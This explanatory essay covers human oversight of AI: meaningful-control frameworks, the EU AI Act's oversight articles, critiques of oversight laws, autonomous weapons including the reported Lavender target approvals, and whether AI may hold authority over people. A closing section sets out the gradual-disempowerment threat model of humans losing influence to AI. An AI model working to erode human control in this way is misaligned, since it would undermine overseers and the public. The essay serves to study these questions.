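In the 2010s, campaigners against autonomous weapons began to demand "meaningful human control" over the use of force. They wanted people, not computers, to control decisions to kill and to be morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars took up the phrase before anyone had a detailed account of what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

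The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would have behaved differently if either had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would therefore have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

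The bank's software has a similar fault. The bank wants to avoid lending to people who won't repay. Four months without income is a bad sign if an applicant keeps losing jobs, but much less so if she had an operation and has recovered. The software's estimate is 22 per cent in both cases. The bank could give the software more information or stop using it on files with an unexplained gap in income. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise suggest that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if the road layout keeps cyclists away from it.

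The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately blame her for its effects. Suppose the bank's developers know that the software can't recognise an illness, but regard refusals as the officers' business. The risk director accepts responsibility for refusals, but believes that the software checks the reasons for a gap. The bank doesn't meet the condition, because nobody there both knows the software's limits and feels responsible for what it does.

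On this account, a person can control an outcome from a distance, through decisions she made long before. Control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians may have meaningful human control over it and still commit a war crime. The conditions help identify who should answer for a system, but meeting them isn't evidence that the system treats people well.

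Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also leave open whose reasons count. The bank's shareholders want few defaults, the applicant wants someone to consider her circumstances, and the legislature wants lenders not to discriminate. They accept that people who agree on the definition may still disagree about whether a particular system meets it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to give engineers something more practical to work with. They proposed four properties of a system under meaningful human control:

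- People have set explicit limits on where the system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and it stays within them.
- The people and the system have adequate and compatible pictures of the situation and of each other.
- Each person's responsibility matches her ability and authority, as in Flemisch's consistency rule.
- Clear links connect what the system does to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

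At the bank, a rule could keep the software from deciding files with an unexplained gap, and the screen could show officers that nobody has verified the applicant's income. Each refusal could name the director who set the threshold. An inspector could check all three measures, although a name on a refusal doesn't prove that the director understands the software.

### Four ways to fail

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the overseer instead of the system. They see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that a person can do this only if she meets four conditions. The last column of the table describes an officer who meets three of them but not the fourth.

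| Condition | What the overseer needs | How the loan officer could lack only this |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that would really change the outcome | She concludes that the refusal is wrong and enters an objection, but the bank sends the letter regardless |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know what to do about it | She may overrule the software, but the bank shows her only an average monthly income, so she never learns of the gap |
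| Self-control | The capacity to choose an action and carry it through | She has seen the gap and knows that a phone call would explain it, but after a double shift she is so tired that she presses "confirm" out of habit |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risks that she is there to reduce | She thinks the refusal is wrong and could stop it, but she loses part of her bonus when an approved loan goes bad, so she lets it stand |

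Each failure needs its own remedy. Training won't help an officer whose objections have no effect, and a more prominent override button won't help one who sees only an average. Some measures can also work against each other. Sterz and colleagues suggest that an overseer who has to explain her decisions may be more attentive, but also less willing to override the system if only overrides require a report.

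Sterz and colleagues point out that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. So if a bank excuses its officer because she had no real chance to catch the error, it also admits that it had no effective oversight. The officer protecting her bonus, however, is fully responsible for the refusal even though she is useless as an overseer.

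People seem to notice when they lack control. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash than participants who had a meaningful choice. But such feelings are an imperfect guide to whether an overseer has control, because she could also feel powerless if nobody had shown her how to stop the system.

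Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave terms such as "sufficient" knowledge vague because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. This makes the conditions widely applicable but hard to verify. An officer might seem to meet all four of them and still overturn so many correct answers that her review increases the bank's error rate. One could argue that her mistakes show she lacks epistemic access, but nobody could discover that by inspecting her screen and job description.

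### From one overseer to several

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. At a minimum, the person takes over when the system fails. A more demanding form requires the person to detect the system's errors. The most demanding form requires the person and the system together to outperform either alone, which experiments on reviewers suggest will be difficult.

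They also divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight resembles Baum and Laux's synchronous correction, in which a person stops a particular refusal, and systemic oversight resembles their asynchronous correction, in which a person changes the software for later applicants. In compliance oversight, someone checks whether the bank is meeting its legal obligations and can order a correction. People in different layers have to share what they find. If the officer stops the software from refusing the woman with the van but can't report its mistake to anyone, the officer will have to step in again for the next applicant.

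Gaube and colleagues break monitoring into steps that can fail separately. The information is available if the bank statements show the gap, but the officer may not notice it on page nine of a twelve-page file. If she does notice it, she may misinterpret it as a sign that the applicant lost her job. To intervene, she needs the capability, such as permission and skill, and a feasible action, such as a phone call she has time to make.

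The framework comes with a template for documenting who oversees what. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed that two people shared the duty of oversight and that each might leave it to the other. The template can therefore expose gaps on paper, but these trials didn't measure whether it leads to fewer or less serious harms, which would be the decisive evidence by the framework's own standard.

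### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act places its most detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses whether individuals are creditworthy. Article 14 covers the provider, which builds the system, and Article 26 covers the deployer, which uses it. A European bank that developed its own scoring software would be both provider and deployer.

According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use.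 As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Most of this list concerns causal power and epistemic access. The item on automation bias is weak, because a person can know about the bias and still have it. A provider might try to satisfy it with a paragraph in the manual, but hiding the score until the officer has recorded her own view could change what she does. Article 14 doesn't specify how much time an overseer should have for each case.

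A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, for example when a camera system matches faces in a crowd against a list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Suppose each person rejects 40 per cent of false matches and 5 per cent of correct ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept a false match 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6), compared with 60 per cent for one person. Requiring both to agree also means wrongly rejecting almost 10 per cent of correct matches instead of 5. The second check adds less protection if the same resemblance misleads both people.

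National or EU law may waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate. These are areas where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation. Article 26 provides some protection when police search recorded footage, because they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Employers must inform workers before using such a system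 on them. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance, and keep the logs as part of the records those rules require.

The bank would have to tell the woman with the van that it was using a high-risk system to help decide her application. It is less clear whether the act would protect her from the 30-second review. The officer may have the required competence, training and authority, so a regulator would probably have to argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, or that the bank was ignoring the provider's instructions. Unlike the Platform Work Directive, neither article explicitly protects an overseer from punishment for overriding the system.

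### When the rules apply

Articles 14 and 26 don't yet apply to the bank. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Other parts of the act already apply, including transparency rules that took effect in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

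Even in December 2027, the bank's current software may remain exempt. The act will cover a high-risk system already in use by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The same rule applies to new copies of an older model that a provider keeps selling. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but private lenders have no such deadline. A bank that discovered how badly its software treats people with a gap in their income might therefore hesitate to redesign it, because a significant change would end the exemption. In the meantime, Article 22 of the data protection regulation still covers the bank's solely automated decisions.

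### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, argued in 2022 that laws requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Many relied on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes, although evidence suggested that people can't do this reliably. Green argued that such policies make flawed software seem acceptable, because a person is supposedly there to catch its errors. When the software causes harm, the agency that bought it and the company that sold it can blame that person.

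*The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the AI Act, is less pessimistic. It treats oversight as a necessary safeguard but warns that its present form may give only an illusion of control.

Green's claim about human ability is well supported as a generalisation, but it has exceptions. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did find a system's errors. They also describe a method in which the software proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set has only one answer, the software decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. Limiting people's choices this way made the joint decisions more accurate for some tasks.

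The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad software is harder to prove, because it depends on what the agency would have done without them. The rules did harm if the agency would otherwise have abandoned the software, but even a mediocre overseer might be an improvement if the agency would have used it with nobody watching. The *Loomis* case fits Green's description fairly well, because the court answered doubts about a secret score with written warnings to judges and let them keep using the score. Blame-shifting is easier to observe, as when prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber after the crash in Tempe.

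Johann Laux, Baum's co-author on gates and switches, proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers are fallible. Democracies already do this with officials instead of simply trusting them to behave well. Laux's principles include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting their terms and having them decide collectively. The bank could rotate its officers, have a second officer decide some files without seeing the first decision, and let applicants appeal to someone outside the branch. Laux takes these principles from democratic theory, so they still need testing on people who oversee AI. Officers who all learned the job from the same software might also agree with each other's mistakes.

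Regulators could test the overseers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that the bank has a stop button, but would need an experiment to find out whether the officer would press it at the right moment.

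Such an experiment can take a lot of staff time. Suppose the bank's software is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so that an officer's review helps only if she is more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong recommendation as to overturn a right one. The bank gives her 100 files with wrong recommendations and 100 with right ones. She corrects 60 of the wrong ones and overturns 5 of the right ones, a ratio of 12 to 1. At ten minutes a file, the test takes 33 hours. But her true rate of overturning right recommendations could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent, so the true ratio could be as low as 5 or as high as 30. The bank would need many more files to know whether her review helps.

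Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the agency instead of the people it judges. However, if the agency's caseworkers make more mistakes than the software, those extra mistakes might continue while the agency gathers evidence. The agency could shorten the delay by running the software alongside its staff for a few months without letting the output affect anyone, though overseers may be more careful during a trial than a year later.

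Green's critique is strongest against rules that require only that a human be present. Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee "effectively", so a regulator could demand evidence like that from the loan officer's test. We won't know whether regulators will do so until the rules apply.

### Weapons and the 20-second check

Oversight is hardest to secure in war, where a delay may get soldiers killed and no later review can undo a killing. The US Department of Defense issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use.

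The directive doesn't define "appropriate". US officials have explained that the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgement needn't mean manual control. A commander might use her judgement to decide where and when to launch a weapon, but then be unable to affect which target it hits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept in principle that a person can control a weapon through such earlier decisions, but they doubt that commanders know enough to do so today. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to assess beforehand, including whether the weapon can comply with the laws of war in that place, whether the staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A procedure can require a general to consider all this even if she isn't able to assess it.

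The best-known allegations of token oversight concern Lavender, a system used by the Israeli army. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. According to these accounts, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

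The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The army's rule and the officers' accounts could both be accurate, because a duty to verify each target doesn't show how long anyone spent doing so. Records of how long officers spent on each name and how many names they rejected would be much better evidence.

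If the officers' accounts are right, someone checking names at that pace could approve 180 an hour, about 18 of them mistakes. Checking the target's sex would catch only the mistakes in which the target was a woman. The officer could reject a name but didn't know enough to do it well. Commanders who set this routine while knowing the error rate would have had much more control. The system might even have been under meaningful human control by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition, because it did what its commanders were willing to accept. That control would make the commanders responsible for the deaths of people who were not militants, and it wouldn't make the attacks lawful.

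Governments haven't agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. In November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons, met in Geneva. An expert group had given them "elements for an instrument", a possible basis for a new agreement, to consider. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate an agreement that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

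The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, carried by WFTV. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement. Some observers and former military officers therefore suggest that states prepare to negotiate elsewhere. Willing countries could then adopt a treaty without Russia's consent, but that treaty wouldn't bind countries that didn't join.

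## Is it acceptable for AI to have authority over people?

Laws that require human oversight assume that a person should be able to overrule the machine. If the machine makes better decisions than she does, letting her overrule it can do harm, usually to someone else, such as a patient or a loan applicant. It might therefore be acceptable for an AI to have authority over people in some matters, meaning permission to make decisions they have to accept. A bank's software would have such authority over loan applicants if its refusals were final.

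### What human control can cost

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both began with a patient's first complaint and had to ask questions and order tests before naming a diagnosis. On 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83.2 per cent of the time and the physicians 36.1 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency department cases, the figures were 80.3 and 46.8 per cent. If the emergency results held in a real hospital, unaided doctors would misdiagnose 335 more patients in every thousand than the AI would.

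These results might not hold. The AI questioned another program, which answered from the case file, so nobody had to interpret a frightened or confused patient. The physicians worked alone, and UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or teams would usually handle the difficult cases. That objection is weaker for the emergency cases, which are closer to a generalist's ordinary work. But the recorded diagnoses weren't fully reliable. Clinicians who rechecked 71 cases in the wider emergency collection corrected 13 diagnoses, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*. The study also didn't measure whether treatment improved.

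The study also did not test a doctor who uses the system and can overrule it, the arrangement most hospitals would probably choose. By the review formula, she would improve on the system's emergency diagnoses only if she were about four times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to overrule a right one.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver on the streets of five American urban areas. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023.

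Waymo made this comparison itself, and raised the figure for human drivers to account for the 32 per cent of injury crashes missing from police records. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reported an 81 per cent reduction from its independent analysis of about 50 million earlier miles.

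Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. It also covers places where it rarely snows and can't adjust for the time of day, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* adds that there are still too few miles to measure fatal crashes separately, and that the cars often run empty between rides. Even if half the miles were driven without passengers, injury crashes per mile with a passenger would be about 64 per cent below the human rate.

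Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the figures for human drivers include old cars and distracted drivers, so the gap between them and Waymo may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This objection matters for judging how much of the gap is due to the driving software, but it matters less to a city choosing between Waymo and the cars and drivers it actually has. If that city banned the robotaxis and people drove the same trips themselves, more people would probably get hurt.

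Human control can also make decisions less fair. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whose work Danaher discusses in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), argues that automation protects minorities by leaving less room for officials' prejudices. He suggests that members of a privileged majority may prefer human officials because they can count on bias in their own favour. Danaher replies that programmers can build the same biases into software, though careful ones may be able to reduce them. Still, a bank can test its software for such bias much more easily than it can test a loan officer.

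### Could an AI meet Raz's test?

Making better decisions doesn't automatically give anyone a right to be obeyed. A neighbour who understands money better than you do can't order you to sell your car. Joseph Raz gave an influential account of what else authority requires in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that a directive normally binds a person if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following it than by deciding for herself. She then lets the directive replace her own weighing of those reasons, instead of treating it as one more reason to weigh.

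The loan officer in the earlier example wants to lend to people who will repay. The software was more accurate than she was about applicants with regular incomes, so she serves her own aim better by treating its answers about them as binding. She was more accurate about applicants with irregular incomes, so she has no such reason to treat its answers about them as binding. Raz accepted that authority varies in this way. He thought a government might have authority over most people about the safety of medicines but not over an expert pharmacologist.

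This test does not require the authority to be human. But Raz held that a directive must be, or at least be presented as, someone's view of what its subjects ought to do. Scoring software probably has no views, but the bank could adopt the software's answers as its own.

By Raz's test, the software might have authority over the officer but not over the woman with the van. A refusal doesn't help her act on her reasons, since she needs the van and would repay the loan. To justify its power over her, the bank would have to show that the lending rules serve applicants too, perhaps by keeping them out of debts they can't afford. A diagnostic system's power over a patient is much easier to justify, because the patient also wants the right diagnosis.

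Raz distinguishes clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, the total may be wrong by thousands and no one could tell without redoing the sum. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the mistake is obvious, however small. Raz left open whether clearly mistaken directives bind. An exception for them would do little harm, because people could recognise such mistakes without redoing the machine's work. For example, after her phone call about the operation, the officer can see that the refusal is wrong without recalculating the score.

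### Decisions that people can't follow

Critics often call automated decisions illegitimate without using any theory of legitimacy, as *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) complains. Danaher does use one. He defines "algocracy" as a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions, and he is concerned with public decisions that the state can enforce. His argument has three steps:

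1. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces people's scope for both.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher thinks accurate results aren't enough to make AI authority acceptable, because legitimacy depends on the procedure as well as the outcome. Torturing witnesses would be unacceptable even if it led to more accurate verdicts. He borrows the structure of the argument from David Estlund, who considered whether people with superior knowledge should rule. Estlund thought that even if they governed better, the public could object to being ruled on the basis of reasons it had no access to.

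Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to whichever shelf has room. The workers know that this saves space, but they can't find anything without the software. He fears that public decisions will also come to rely on systems that people can't follow. If an algorithm selects people for tax audits, he thinks they need to be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, not just know that it looks for likely evaders. Trade secrecy, machine learning and the layering of programs on top of one another make that difficult.

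Taken strictly, the first step would rule out some human institutions that most people accept. An English or American jury can convict someone without giving reasons. Citizens take part, but the defendant can't examine what persuaded them. Tax offices also keep some audit criteria secret so that evaders can't plan around them. Danaher could reply that people can at least question an official, but officials don't always know what swayed them. It is more reasonable to treat opacity as one serious drawback among others, and Danaher too weighs it against better results and fairer treatment. The drawback is greatest when software replaces an open hearing, and smaller when it replaces an official who already decided in private.

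Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads to violations of people's rights and of duties owed to them. Algorithms don't seem to have duties in the relevant sense, so standards designed for human rulers apply to them with less force. This may be right about the algorithm, but it doesn't excuse the agency that uses it. A tax office that can't explain why it is auditing someone has failed in its duty to that person, even if the software has no duties.

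### Power without a check

In the republican tradition of political philosophy, freedom means not living under another's arbitrary power. Philip Pettit, who defends this view, uses the example of a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes, but he could at any time, so the slave isn't free. On this view, a lending system could treat every applicant well and still dominate them if its owners could change its rules at will without having to answer for it.

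This argument also applies to many human bureaucracies, as republicans intend. They favour courts, elections and published laws because officials can dominate people too. A foreman who may dismiss anyone he dislikes has more arbitrary power than software that applies a published rule and allows appeals. The objection is therefore to unaccountable power, and replacing unaccountable software with an equally unaccountable manager wouldn't answer it.

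*Freedom under algorithms* (2025) mentions the republican view but develops another argument, that people managed by algorithms can't foresee the consequences of their choices. In its example, a diner orders the healthiest dish on the menu but always gets something random instead, so she can't use her choices to improve her health. Similarly, a driver who can't tell what will happen if he declines a trip can't plan his working life. The problem is partly technical, because systems that adapt better to a changing world also tend to be harder to predict. It is also partly social, because employees learn to predict a human boss by dealing with her, and they lose that way of predicting when software replaces her.

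Human bosses can be erratic too, and the article doesn't specify how much foresight a free person needs. Some software is easier to predict than any boss. If the bank published its 15 per cent limit and let people check their own estimates before applying, they would know the answer in advance, which they couldn't if it depended on an officer's judgement. The argument is much stronger against Uber's trip-by-trip pricing, which made drivers' pay harder to predict.

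### Can a machine owe anyone a justification?

A bank's software could print "four months without income" on a refusal letter, but that wouldn't make it accountable to the applicant. Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) argues that holding someone accountable means making a demand of someone who can recognise it as a reason to act. If software can't do that, only people can owe the applicant a justification. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson's *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) argues that people in court should be judged by those who could one day stand trial themselves, which excludes machines.

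A clerk who reads out a rule she didn't write and can't change isn't justifying it either. People tolerate this in a bureaucracy if someone higher up has to defend the rule. The same could be true of software. The claim about justification therefore supports having a person who answers for each decision, but it doesn't show that a person must make it.

However, that person must be able to give an adequate answer. A 95 per cent accuracy rate may justify using the software, but it doesn't explain why the bank refused this applicant. If she contests the refusal, someone at the bank must be able to either defend it with reasons that apply to her or reopen the file.

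### What explanation, appeal and revocation can fix

The table shows how far three common safeguards would meet these objections.

| Objection | Explanation | Appeal | Power to revoke the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can't understand or take part in decisions | Helps them understand, if it covers the factors in their own case | Lets them take part, but only after the decision | Gives them a say in whether to use the system, if they share this power |
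| The power is unaccountable | Can expose abuse but not stop it | Can correct a decision, if the reviewer is independent | Can end the abuse, if the people affected share this power |
| Workers can't foresee the consequences of their choices | Helps if it comes beforehand and the rules stay the same | Corrects some surprises afterwards | Helps little from day to day |
| Nobody owes them a justification | Supplies reasons, but not a person who must defend them | Supplies such a person | Makes someone answerable for keeping the system |

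Appeals have an advantage over routine review because the affected people choose which cases a person examines. Suppose a bank's software refuses 120 of 400 applicants each day and 12 of them appeal. At ten minutes per case, an officer could hear the appeals in two hours but would need almost 67 to review all 400 files. Applicants who know something the software doesn't, such as the reason for a gap in income, have the most to gain from appealing. The bank would keep most of the software's accuracy and still find many of its worst mistakes. But some people with a good case won't appeal because they are too busy or assume the computer must be right.

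A pedestrian hit by a driverless car cannot undo the injury by appealing. When harm is this immediate and irreversible, people have to exercise control beforehand, by testing and licensing the cars and being able to take them off the road. A patient is better protected because she can refuse the treatment an AI recommends. The same degree of machine authority may therefore be acceptable in one setting and not in another, even if the error rates are identical.

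It also matters who can revoke the arrangement. The bank's risk director has change authority and could withdraw the software tomorrow, but that doesn't protect the woman with the van from the director. She has some protection if she can go to another lender, or if voters can make the legislature regulate lending. Revoking the arrangement also requires officers who can still judge loans without the software.

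### Is human control valuable in itself?

If human control mattered only for its results, there would be no reason to keep it once a machine made good enough decisions. In *A new control problem?* (2022), Nyholm considers whether control over AI is also good in itself. He observes that writers on AI risk tend to treat more control as better, although people don't think this about control in general. Many philosophers regard self-control as good in itself, but it is wrong to want complete control over another person. Nyholm suggests that control over an AI may be good in itself if it is a form of self-control.

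This distinction weakens the case for keeping the loan officer. Her control over applicants needs to be justified by its results because it is control over other people. The woman with the van gains no control over her own life when a human refuses her instead of a machine. Control may have value in itself when she decides how to run her business, and perhaps when citizens decide together which laws to live under. Even if software could choose a more suitable husband for her, she might reasonably want to choose for herself and risk a mistake.

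Raz later added to his theory the condition that authority is justified only in matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. This condition is easily met in an emergency diagnosis, where hardly anyone values the chance to guess, but is harder to meet in the choice of a career or a government. Someone who values self-government for its own sake can therefore welcome an AI that brakes for pedestrians and still object to one that writes the laws, however good its laws would be.

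### Many reasonable handovers

Transfers of control to AI could each pass all these tests and still do harm together, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. Companies needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people. The argument doesn't depend on an AI rebelling or anyone planning to seize power.

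Suppose a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would threaten most of its income, so it has to listen to workers. If AI did most of the work and wage taxes fell to 10 per cent of revenue, the government could ignore a strike. People could still vote, but they would have lost one way of defending that right. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that are funded by oil and so depend less on their citizens. They also expect losses of human influence to reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion.

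Competition is thought to keep the process going. A bank that retains slow human officers loses customers to one that doesn't, even if both banks would prefer a world in which people still made the decisions.

Sceptics reply that people's influence doesn't depend only on being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court their votes. People may also own the companies that use AI and share in the profits, although this protects only the owners. These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but pensioners live in societies that still depend on workers, many of whom expect to retire themselves. Nobody knows whether pensioners would keep their influence if hardly anyone worked.

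Another reply is that AI systems that reliably served their users could warn them about the danger and help them organise against it. This would help if the problem were ignorance, but it would do less about competition, because a bank manager who fully understands the danger may still lose her customers if she acts alone. Governments have sometimes solved such problems by imposing the same rules on all competitors, as they did with child labour, so competitive pressure isn't decisive either. The argument is better supported as an explanation of how people could lose influence than as a prediction that they will.

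Judging handovers one at a time can miss their combined effect. Raz's test is whether a person would do better by following a particular directive, and thousands of directives could pass it while people gradually lost the ability to manage without them. Each bank could truthfully say that its arrangement was revocable, even if the country no longer had enough trained officers for all the banks to revoke theirs at once.

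To keep that ability, the bank could have its officers decide a random 5 per cent of applications without the software. They would handle 20 files a day, which would take three hours and 20 minutes. Where the software is more accurate, some of those 20 applicants would get a worse decision than it would have given them. The bank would be asking applicants to bear a small risk so that people could still take back control of lending decisions.
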